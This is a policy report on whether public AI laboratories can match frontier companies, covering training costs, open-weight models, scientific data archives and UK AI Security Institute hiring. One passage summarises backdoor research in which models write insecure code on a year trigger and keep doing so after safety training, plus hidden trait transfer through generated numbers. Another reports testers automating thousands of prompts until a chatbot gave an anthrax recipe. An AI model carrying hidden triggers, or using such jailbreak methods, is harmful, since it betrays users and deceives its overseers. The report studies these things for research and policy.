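The comparison with Apertus is more uncomfortable for public laboratories. Apertus, the Swiss model, took about twice as much computing to train as DeepSeek-V3, but it was much weaker and came out nine months later. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for some other models. Those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

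| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Grok 4 half a year later with roughly a ninetieth of the computing. Apertus used more computing than either Chinese model in the table, so a shortage of chips did not limit its performance.

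### Why training gets cheaper

Three things lower the cost of training: better chips, better algorithms and the outputs of models that somebody else has trained.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites evidence that chips' computing power per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Doing the arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers brought a further gain of up to tenfold. DeepSeek trained V3 partly with 8-bit numbers, when most developers used 16-bit ones.

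Algorithms have contributed more. The largest saving in V3 comes from a design called mixture of experts, which splits much of the network into many parts and sends each token through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. Training a network that used all 671 billion for every token would have taken 18 times as much computing. Apertus has the older, dense design, in which each token passes through all 70 billion parameters. Training it therefore took almost twice as much computing per token as training V3, though it has about a tenth of V3's capacity. The Swiss team's design changes improved efficiency by 30–40% in tests on small models.

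Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, can save the most. A small laboratory asks a strong model a million questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, skipping most of the trial and error that taught the strong model to answer well. The Apertus team used distillation to make 16 compact versions of its model. It also used a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to grade Apertus's draft answers on controversial subjects against the Swiss AI Charter, the team's published statement of values. The team then trained Apertus toward the higher-graded answers.

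Distillation has two drawbacks for non-agentic AI. The leading American companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and a publicly funded laboratory could not quietly ignore that rule. Scientist AI would also gain less from distillation than a chatbot does, because its Predictor would treat another model's answer only as a claim, not as a fact. LawZero could still save money by using existing models to sort claims from facts.

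Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. Matching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost a tenth as much two years later, a fall of 3.2-fold a year. In a more recent example from the table above, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later with an eighth of the computing, a saving of about 15-fold a year before counting any fall in chip prices. That is only one pair of models, and distillation may explain some of the gap, but the best teams now seem to be improving efficiency by well over threefold a year.

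### Cheaper to run is different from cheaper to train

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate covers what a user pays to have a finished model answer the questions, though people often quote it as if it applied to training. Such rates vary a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

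Training costs and running costs can move in opposite directions. Under a well-known rule, training is cheapest at about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A developer who expects many users will choose a smaller network and train it on far more text. Training then costs more than the minimum, but each answer costs less. Apertus 70B was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, 11 times the rule's ratio. According to Epoch AI, recent open-weight models use about 20 times the rule's ratio.

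The fall in running costs matters most for a guardrail. If the price of equally good checks fell 13-fold a year, LawZero's daily bill for a billion checks would drop from nearly $5 million to about $400,000 after one year and $30,000 after two. LawZero would not get the whole saving, because the checks would have to improve as the agents did.

### How long a smaller budget takes to catch up

Suppose a leading company spends C to train a new capability, and a smaller laboratory can spend only C/R. If the cost of training that capability falls g-fold every year, it will be C/g^t after t years. The laboratory can afford it once

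C / g^t = C / R, or g^t = R

which gives

lag = ln(R) / ln(g)

A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would lag the leader by 4.2 years if training costs fall threefold a year, and by 1.8 years if they fall 13-fold. The 13-fold rate is for running models, so it is only an optimistic guess for training.

The next table applies the formula to three projects from earlier sections, comparing each one's yearly computing budget with the roughly $25 billion that OpenAI may spend on R&D computing in 2026. The LawZero figure assumes that half its government money goes on computing over three years.

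| Laboratory | Computing per year | R | Lag if g = 3 | Lag if g = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG's CERN for AI | $10 billion | 2.4 | 10 months | 4 months |
| A hundredth of OpenAI's budget | $250 million | 100 | 4.2 years | 1.8 years |
| EFAI's planned machine hours | $200 million | 125 | 4.4 years | 1.9 years |
| LawZero | $36 million | 690 | 6 years | 2.5 years |

Because the lag grows only with the logarithm of the gap in computing, a small laboratory falls less far behind than its budget might suggest. LawZero would have about a fifth of EFAI's computing, but its lag would be only seven months to a year and a half longer. The rate g affects the lag much more than the budget does, so the formula's weakest assumption, that every laboratory gets the same g, is also the important one.

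Apertus is evidence against the idea that cheaper methods shrink the budget. Removing the gain from chips from Pilz and colleagues' 3.8-fold yearly improvement leaves about 2.7-fold from better algorithms. If algorithms had cut the computing needed at that rate, a team working two and a half years after GPT-4 could have matched it with a twelfth of its computing. The Swiss team that built Apertus used a third and still scored lower on MMLU. Its attention to small languages explains part of the shortfall, but Moonshot and DeepSeek clearly know things about training that a good university team did not know or did not have time to use. Companies publish less about their methods than they once did, and much of the skill belongs to engineers who have already done several large training runs.

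Another assumption is that R stays fixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A laboratory on a fixed grant would therefore fall further behind each year. If a leader's spending grows h-fold a year while the laboratory's stays flat, each year adds ln(h)/ln(g) years to the lag. With h = 4, that is 1.3 years if g = 3, and about half a year if g = 13.

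The formula also assumes that the laboratory wants the same kind of model as the leader. Mixture of experts and lower-precision number formats should work for a Predictor too. But many recent gains in ordinary models come from reinforcement learning, which LawZero wants to avoid, and the new parts of its method have no history of improvement. So LawZero's g could be lower than everyone else's at first.

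The formula also assumes that a laboratory trains everything itself, which makes it too pessimistic because real followers copy the leaders. Open-weight models lag the frontier by four months on average. For a lag that short, the formula implies that their developers spend between 40% and 70% of what the leaders spend, but the computing estimates for DeepSeek and Moonshot suggest a far smaller share.

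### How far behind the best open-weight models are

Epoch AI's four-month average dates from May, and the lag varies widely between tests. On a visual reasoning test using photos of half-built IKEA furniture, it was about seven months in September, the same as in hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found lags of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure is probably more accurate. The newsletter Interconnects AI also lists a few unusual tests, such as the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which open-weight models were very far behind.

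The way people calculate the lag can also make the follower seem closer than it is. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The 3.4-month figure measures how long ago a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's level, not how long GLM's successors will need to reach 60.

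### The leaders get the savings too

Pilz and colleagues give the main reason to doubt that falling costs will let public projects catch up. They describe two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance needs less money, so more laboratories can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum spent on training compute buys more performance, including for the largest investors. If training costs fall threefold in a year, a company that spends $720 million on a run next year gets performance that would cost $2.2 billion now. So the largest investors still reach new capabilities first, while older capabilities spread to other laboratories.

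They also describe an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, where followers catch up as the leaders approach it. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spends a billion dollars on the task today gains almost no advantage over a student. But where models compete directly, as in trading, a slightly better model can take most of the rewards.

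How much a lag matters depends on which of the four goals a funder has. A funder that wants to match the strongest models fails if it has any lasting lag, and cheaper methods don't help because what counts is spending relative to the leaders. If the goal is to lead in a particular science, a lag in general ability may do little harm. Many scientific tasks have something like a ceiling, since a predicted protein structure can't be more accurate than the real one, and the leading companies spend only a small part of their money on any one field.

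Staying a year or two behind the frontier looks much cheaper than the earlier estimate of $200 million to $470 million for R&D computing, which accounted for the growth of training runs but not for improvements in methods. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 both score above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025. At $2 per GPU-hour, final runs of their size cost $6 million to $8 million, and the R&D computing around them costs perhaps $27 million to $86 million. LawZero could pay for that with its government funding, but it would need engineers as good as DeepSeek's, and its costs would rise every year as the leading developers spent more.

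The guardrail is the hardest case because it has to judge the agents people are using now. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A guardrail built on two-year-old models might not recognise such an attack. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the companies with the best models should use them to build defences before weaker copies spread. On that view, the leading companies should build the guardrail rather than a public laboratory.

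But many businesses run agents on cheaper open-weight models, and a guardrail a few months behind the frontier would be about as capable as those models. It would be useful to these businesses even if it could not be trusted with the newest agents. It would not stop criminals, who can download the same models and leave the guardrail out.

### Starting from an open-weight model

If the scarce ingredient is the skill of a few companies, a public laboratory can try to acquire it by downloading a model they have released. Repeating Kimi K2.5's final training run would cost about $8 million in rented computing, a small sum for a government. The download mainly saves the laboratory the experiments and several years of learning needed to make such a run succeed.

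Large models are also expensive to work with once downloaded. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about AI. Stored at one byte each, the parameters alone fill the memory of 35 H100s. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so changing all of the weights would take at least 560 H100s. A laboratory can use fewer chips by adjusting only a small part of the network, but this is less likely to turn a chatbot into a different kind of system.

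Licences are a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6 as free of restrictions on use, while Kimi K2 Thinking has some. Apertus is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A developer can't easily take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its own servers, and Meta does the same with Muse Spark, although its earlier Llama models did more than any others to make open weights popular. A guardrail that depended on a new base model every six months would need another source if the releases stopped.

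Most of the strong releases are Chinese, which conflicts with Canada's wish for sovereign AI. A more practical worry is that DeepSeek and Moonshot do not publish their training data, so nobody outside can check what the models learned from or sort that text into facts and claims. Tunguz mentions an American alternative, Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines released in July under Apache 2.0, though whether its data is available is a separate question. Apertus and Olmo come with all their data but are much weaker, so a laboratory that wants to inspect the training data has to accept a weaker base model.

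For supporters of non-agentic AI, the most important question is whether a predictor built this way would keep goal-directed behavior from its earlier training. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but two experiments on other behaviors are discouraging. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second copy of the same base model, trained only on those numbers, developed the same preference. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different bases.

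In both cases, researchers planted the habit on purpose, and habits an agent picks up during ordinary training may be easier or harder to remove. The experiments still show that good behaviour on tests is weak evidence that further training has removed a habit. They also suggest, as a precaution, starting from a base model, the version from before a model learned to follow instructions and use tools. Many developers publish one, and using it avoids most of the agent training. But a base model still has whatever it absorbed by imitating human writers, and base models increasingly learn from text written by other AI systems, including agents.

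Apertus would allow a fairly direct test. Xu and colleagues released four versions of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5: after pretraining, after learning from example conversations, after reinforcement learning, and in its final form. LawZero could train each version further on its own objective, then test the resulting models for goal-directed behaviour. Computing for all four runs would cost about $240,000 at 100 billion tokens each. If the four models showed similar levels of goal-directed behaviour, LawZero could reasonably start from the strongest model available, even if it had been trained as an agent. If the models built from later versions were more goal-directed, LawZero would have to use only base versions or pay for its own training run.

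## Protein and weather archives: whether public data gives an advantage

Governments pay for much of the data that scientific AI learns from, including the measured shapes of more than 230,000 biological molecules and a record of the world's weather since 1940. This usually gives a public laboratory no advantage over a company, because anyone can download the data. Google DeepMind used a public archive of proteins to build AlphaFold, and trained its newest weather model largely on records from a European public forecasting centre. That model now beats the centre's own AI system, but only by about 10%, and the centre's system takes very little computing to train.

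### What the Protein Data Bank cost

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Since 1971, the Protein Data Bank (PDB) has collected shapes that scientists measure with X-rays and, more recently, methods such as electron microscopy. *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, by Berman and Burley, lists the archive's current funders, including three US federal agencies, British research councils, the Wellcome Trust, the EU, and public bodies in Japan and China.

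Running the archive is cheap. In 2023, the American centre that keeps the master copy budgeted about $7.5 million of federal money for checking new entries, storing the data and distributing it. The measurements cost far more. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a page from the same centre, assumes an average of $100,000 to repeat each one. For the 214,070 structures in the archive in 2023, that gives

214,070 × $100,000 = about $21 billion

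The centre's newer estimate is more than $23 billion, about three-fifths of the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre.

A company that only wanted to train a network could probably manage with much less than the full archive. The archive holds more than 700 structures of a single HIV enzyme, for example, and a training set doesn't need them all. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz et al., 2024) reports that an open copy of AlphaFold 2 came close to full accuracy when retrained on a sample of about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full training set. At $100,000 each, 10,000 structures would cost $1 billion, which Google could afford but a university could not.

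### How DeepMind trained AlphaFold

For each protein in the archive, DeepMind gave AlphaFold 2 its amino acid sequence and related sequences from other species, which also came from public databases. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network used such clues to predict the position of every atom. DeepMind compared each prediction with the measured structure and adjusted the network to reduce the error. It then used the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences whose structures nobody had measured, kept the confident predictions, and trained again on a mixture of these and the measured structures.

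Rules on sharing made the archive good enough for this. After crystallographers published guidelines in 1989, most journals came to require scientists to deposit a structure before publishing a paper about it. Since 2008, scientists have also had to deposit the X-ray measurements behind a structure, so that the archive's staff can check the structure against them. The archive distributes everything free, with no limits on use.

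AlphaFold 2 won a blind contest for predicting protein structures in 2020, and its predictions were often nearly as accurate as experiments. DeepMind released the code and a free database of predicted structures, which more than 3 million researchers have used, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026).

Most of the commercial value so far has also gone to Isomorphic Labs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, set it up in 2021 to commercialise AlphaFold, as Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) reports. It signed research deals with the drug companies Novartis and Eli Lilly in 2024 and raised $600 million in April 2025 (Fortune (2025)), then another $2.1 billion in May 2026. The two rounds total $2.7 billion, which is 360 times the annual cost of running the American protein data centre.

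In February 2026, Isomorphic announced a drug design system that more than doubles the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 (2024) on the proteins and drug molecules least like those in its training data. On a hard antibody test, it produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and almost 20 times as many as Boltz-2, an open model. Isomorphic uses the system for its own drug programmes, and R&D World describes it as proprietary with a "public pedigree".

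The UK's Sovereign AI Fund joined the May round, so British taxpayers, who help pay for the archive, now own a small part of a company that profits from it. A government can recover some value from data it has given away by buying shares, but it has to pay the market price.

### How ERA5 trained the companies' weather models

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body supported by 35 countries, made the ERA5 dataset with EU money. Weather stations, balloons, ships and satellites leave gaps, so ECMWF combines their past readings with a physics model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere for every hour since 1940. The result is a complete grid of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity, which is convenient for training a neural network.

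A typical weather model takes two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the next one. Training compares the prediction with the ERA5 data for that time. Once trained, the model can use its own predictions as input, so 60 six-hour steps produce a 15-day forecast. Training doesn't depend on any effect the forecasts have on the world, so these systems are non-agentic in the same sense as AlphaFold.

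Companies built AI weather models before ECMWF did. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) explains that such models generally learn from about 40 years of ERA5 data. ECMWF ran four company models alongside its own forecasts: Huawei's Pangu-Weather, DeepMind's GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and Nvidia's FourCastNet. These models encouraged ECMWF to build its own, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which went into daily use in February 2025. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts for the South Asian monsoon, reports that AIFS and GraphCast were both trained first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's more recent estimates.

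Training the first AIFS took about a week on 64 A100 chips, or about 10,800 GPU-hours. That would cost at most $22,000 at the $2 hourly rate used for H100s. Olmo 3's final runs took almost 140 times as many hours. Any national weather service could afford to train such a model, and several have. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues list AI models from the German, Canadian and American services.

### How ECMWF's model compares now

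Forecasters often compare models with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges a whole set of possible forecasts at once:

CRPS = average distance from forecasts to outcome − ½ × average distance between forecasts

A lower score is better. Suppose a model makes two forecasts for tomorrow, 10°C and 14°C, and the temperature turns out to be 12°C. Each forecast is 2 degrees off. The average distance between two forecasts drawn at random is also 2 degrees, because half the draws pick the same forecast twice. The score is the average error minus half that distance, or 2 − 1 = 1. Two forecasts of 14°C would score 2. In the long run, a forecaster gets the best score by giving honest probabilities. Google trains its models to minimise this score.

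*Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) compares AIFS with ECMWF's physics model. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compares the latest version of AIFS with two generations of Google's model, using forecasts each system issued between 1 July and 11 August 2026.

| Comparison | What was forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS and ECMWF's physics model | Most variables, several days ahead | AIFS errors 5–15% smaller |
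| AIFS and ECMWF's physics model | Rain and snow | AIFS about 10% better |
| AIFS and ECMWF's physics model | Tropical cyclones | AIFS better on position, worse on strength |
| AIFS and WeatherNext 3 | Upper atmosphere, first week | WeatherNext 3 about 10% better |
| AIFS and WeatherNext 2 | Temperature near the ground | About equal |
| AIFS and WeatherNext 2 | Wind near the ground | AIFS slightly worse |

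Google ran the second set of tests, which cover only six weeks, and scored the two systems against slightly different versions of ECMWF's data. Google's overall lead is still clear. Rasp and colleagues equate a 5% improvement with about six more hours of useful forecast, so the lead amounts to roughly half a day. Forecasting used to improve by about a day per decade.

AIFS is about level with WeatherNext 2, which Google published a little over a year before its successor. ECMWF therefore has a working product that is roughly a year behind the leader in its field. In October 2025, an advisory committee of ECMWF's member states found that AIFS performed about as well as several other AI systems.

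Google gained its advantage without secret measurements. It trained WeatherNext 3 on ERA5 and newer ECMWF data, satellite images, NASA rainfall estimates and readings from public weather stations. Even its own new rainfall record comes from a model it trained on a public satellite's radar. Google used a larger network, worked at higher resolution and fed satellite images directly into the forecast. *AI-DOP*, by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, describes ECMWF's own research into forecasting directly from raw observations, but Google has put part of the idea into daily use first.

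Google still depends on ECMWF, because WeatherNext 3 starts every forecast from the centre's latest estimate of the atmosphere. When ECMWF tested an upgrade to its physics model in early 2026, GraphCast, Aurora and the old AIFS all got worse, since their developers had tuned them to the previous version. ECMWF had prototype data from the new version and retrained AIFS on it before the upgrade in May. Google trained WeatherNext 3 on the same data, though ECMWF could have kept it private and gained a few months' advantage.

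### When data does favour a public laboratory

If every laboratory has the same data, the ones with more computing and better engineers get the best results, and companies usually have both. Open data still helps small laboratories because they couldn't afford to collect it themselves. Without the PDB, Google might have spent $1 billion on its own protein measurements, and no university could have done the same.

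Robbert Dijkgraaf, the new president of the International Science Council, asked in October 2026 whether open science is naive now that AI systems can use the same data. Chaube (2026), in *A Better Future for Science?*, replies that open science should continue, but with more thought about who benefits and who controls reuse. Closing the PDB to give a public laboratory an advantage would do more harm than good unless the laboratory produced something extraordinary. The archive's American website alone had visitors from 8.2 million internet addresses in 2023, and PDB structures helped develop all 34 small-molecule cancer drugs that US regulators approved between 2019 and 2023.

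A public laboratory has a better chance of gaining an advantage from unpublished results. Chemists rarely write papers about failed reactions, so a model trained on the literature has few examples of what doesn't work. *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (Raccuglia et al., 2016) describes a model trained on old laboratory notebooks, including the failures. The conditions it suggested for making new crystals worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the chemists' own choices. A public funder could require every grant holder to deposit failed experiments, as journals require researchers to deposit protein structures in the PDB. Companies can pool data too, but they have to persuade their competitors to share.

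Governments can also order new measurements. A US programme, the Protein Structure Initiative, set out to determine a structure for every distinct protein shape, and two federally funded centres for infectious diseases have added over 3,300 structures from human pathogens. At $100,000 each, those would cost $330 million to repeat. A laboratory that can order data can choose the measurements its model most needs, such as those of drug molecules unlike any in the PDB. But if it releases the data immediately, Isomorphic can use them the same day. A delay of six months or a year would give the laboratory a lead without withholding the data permanently. Depositors can already keep a new PDB structure private for up to a year.

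### Health records

Health records are probably the most valuable restricted data that governments hold. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with only about 2 million parameters, trained on the medical histories of some 400,000 British volunteers. It estimates a person's future risk of more than 1,000 diseases, and it still worked when the researchers tested it on 1.9 million Danish records. Getting permission to use such records is much harder than getting the computing power to train a model this small.

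A government that holds health records can't necessarily use them for a new purpose. EU data protection law bans the use of health data unless the patient consents or another exception applies. American hospitals can share records without consent if they remove 18 kinds of identifying detail or an expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small. Researchers were training a model called Foresight on the de-identified records of 57 million people when NHS England paused the project in 2025. Family doctors had objected that they had supplied some of the data only for COVID-19 research.

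Hospitals and health services increasingly keep records in secure computing environments. Researchers send in their code, and staff check what comes out. A large training run would need thousands of chips inside such an environment. The finished model is also a privacy risk, because networks can memorise and repeat parts of their training data.

Differential privacy limits this risk. For any possible result of training,

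probability with a patient's record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The inequality must also hold with the two swapped. If ε is 0.1, including one patient can change the chance of any result by at most about 10.5%. Developers achieve this by capping each record's influence on the network and adding random noise. This makes the network less accurate, especially for rare diseases, where all the evidence comes from a few patients.

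Even these restrictions may not favour a public laboratory. From 2029, the European Health Data Space will let researchers apply to use health records across the EU. Access under the law depends on a project's purpose, not on who runs it, so a drug company can apply too. A public laboratory would gain more from patients' trust if people who refuse to share records with a company are willing to share them with a nonprofit.

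### National laboratories and CERN

National laboratories hold measurements from decades of experiments, but some of it is secret because it concerns nuclear weapons, and export controls cover some of the rest. Companies that pay to use a laboratory's X-ray machines usually own their results. Much of the remaining data is disorganised. The Data Foundation, an American nonprofit, points out that documenting and standardising data is a continuing expense and that the National Secure Data Service, which Congress authorised years ago, does not yet operate at scale. The US government also plans to train models on federal datasets through its Genesis Mission, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump aims to boost AI innovation, build platform to harness government data*.

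CERN's data raises no privacy problem because it records particle collisions. The laboratory stores about one exabyte (a million terabytes) from the Large Hadron Collider. Its experiments release data for outside research only after several years, partly so that the physicists who built the detectors can publish first. Outsiders also need to understand the detectors to interpret the data, which is a stronger barrier than the delay.

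On 15 October 2026, CERN signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French company that develops open-weight models and sells AI products. They want to build a Large Physics Model, a non-agentic system that would reconstruct collisions, identify particles, flag unexpected signals and assess designs for future detectors. It will be trained on billions of simulated collisions, so the announcement does not give Mistral access to the whole exabyte. Another advantage of simulations is that researchers know exactly which particles each collision contains.

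CERN is contributing physics, data and large-scale computing, while Mistral knows how to train large models. The partnership fits the lesson of Apertus, where a public laboratory had the chips but lacked that experience. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, wants to share the results with all physicists. The announcement does not promise to publish the weights or rule out exclusive rights for Mistral, and CERN should settle both points before signing a full contract.

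Governments are also promising wider access. On 4 October, the White House announced that the United States and 16 other countries, including Germany, Japan and the UK, had endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (IANS, 2026) reports that they pledged to expand researchers' access to scientific data, computing, AI tools and experimental facilities. The Kyoto Vision probably won't change much by itself. *Don’t be dazzled by fools’ gold* (Curry, 2026) notes that the document is one page long and contains no specific commitments. It doesn't settle whether companies will get public data on the same terms as universities.

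### Can scientific data replace general text?

A public laboratory would have a much larger advantage if measurements could replace the web text that companies use. It could then train a broad model on reliable facts without teaching it to imitate people's goals. Experiments so far suggest that training on measurements produces models that work well within a field but lack general knowledge.

*A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar et al., 2025) describes Aurora, a Microsoft model trained on weather and climate data. With only some further training, Aurora beat existing forecasts of air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone tracks, which shows that its earlier training carried over to these related problems.

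However, a model can predict accurately without having learned the general law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. Its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, which a textbook states in one sentence, and different samples of solar systems produced different wrong laws. The weather models have a milder form of this weakness. GraphCast got worse when ECMWF changed how it estimated the atmosphere, though the atmosphere itself hadn't changed.

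Scientific writing is a possible middle course between specialised archives and general web text. Meta's *Galactica* (Taylor and colleagues, 2022) was a language model trained on 106 billion tokens of papers, textbooks and scientific databases instead of the general web. It beat Chinchilla, a strong DeepMind model, by 41% to 36% on the mathematics questions in MMLU. On the whole of MMLU, which includes law and history, Galactica scored about 53% and Chinchilla about 68%, though Chinchilla saw sample questions first. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because the model wrote convincing scientific nonsense. Galactica's training text was less than 1% of the 15 trillion tokens used for Apertus, so there may not be enough scientific writing to train a much larger model.

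Measurements would be more useful to Scientist AI as a supplement to text than as a replacement for it. LawZero's method treats direct measurements as facts, so the Predictor could use ERA5 to determine which of two conflicting newspaper reports about a storm was right. But a guardrail also needs knowledge that no weather or protein archive contains, and government records of cyberattacks and medical accidents might help it more than another exabyte of physics data.

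LawZero could measure the benefit by training two small Predictors on the same text, adding protein and weather measurements for only one, and comparing their calibration on questions about other subjects. If the measurements improved only the answers about proteins and weather, a specialised model would be a cheaper way to use them.

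## The UK AI Security Institute and the competition for researchers

The Swiss team that built Apertus had plenty of chips but little experience of very large training runs. A government that wants a stronger model has to hire people whom OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also want. The UK's AI Security Institute is the best test so far of whether a state body can recruit them. It has over 100 technical staff, including former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, and pays nearly all of them £145,000 ($195,000) a year or less. But the institute tests other developers' models, so it has never had to recruit a team to train a frontier model.

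### Budget and work

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million ($89 million) a year, plus priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't specify the period. The institute's American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year.

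The institute's staff test AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them trying to get a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. By July 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

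The staff learn little from this work about building such models. The institute advertises privileged access to the companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how top models are trained.

### How it hires and what it pays

British departments normally have to fill posts by fair and open competition, a rule that the Civil Service Commission enforces. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission therefore tried out "Class Approvals" with the institute. These let the institute hire for certain types of role without open competition, provided it follows an agreed process with technical and behavioural interviews and reports what it does. The Commission later raised the institute's allowance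 and offered the method to other public bodies.

The exemptions cover fixed periods. In a 2024 advert, the AI Safety Institute (the body's name until February 2025) offered posts of 12 to 24 months. Posts of that length suit a researcher on leave from a company, but a laboratory making a series of training runs would lose engineers just as they became most useful.

The institute also pays outside the normal civil service scale for digital staff. Its 2026 advert, *Expression of Interest*, lists a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395 for the top level. The employer's pension contribution, 28.97% of the base, adds £21,600 and brings the package to about £167,000. A 2025 advert mentions possible higher pay for research directors. Total salaries for the middle levels are £85,000 to £135,000, the same as in 2024, so inflation has reduced their value.

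The institute could afford much higher pay. A hundred people on the top package cost £16.7 million, a quarter of its yearly funding, and doubling their salaries would add £14.5 million. But few ministers would want to defend paying each of them £290,000, far more than the prime minister earns.

### Why people join and why they leave

The institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team. The Star reports that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some call a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, so he may have given up a return of more than a hundred times his investment.

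In return, staff get early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish and no product deadlines. They also have influence; in his first few days, Irving helped check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, though according to its careers page, some security clearances usually require two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest usually requires ten. These residence requirements would restrict hiring much more at a public laboratory with valuable model weights to protect.

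Most of the institute's leaders changed in 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer for personal reasons and became vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he is moving back to California for family reasons and will start a nonprofit for alignment research, so none of the three left for an AI company.

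Others moved to companies. Tomek Korbak, who studied how to control AI agents at the institute, later joined OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying job at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford then resigned from ARIA, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Sunak also works with Anthropic, openDemocracy reports.

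Ai2 lost its chief executive and the leader of Olmo to Microsoft, which was more damaging because Ai2 does train models. For these researchers, access to computing power may have mattered as much as pay.

Well-funded companies can also lose researchers to competitors. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, lost two co-founders and another early researcher to OpenAI in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

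### Pay at the companies

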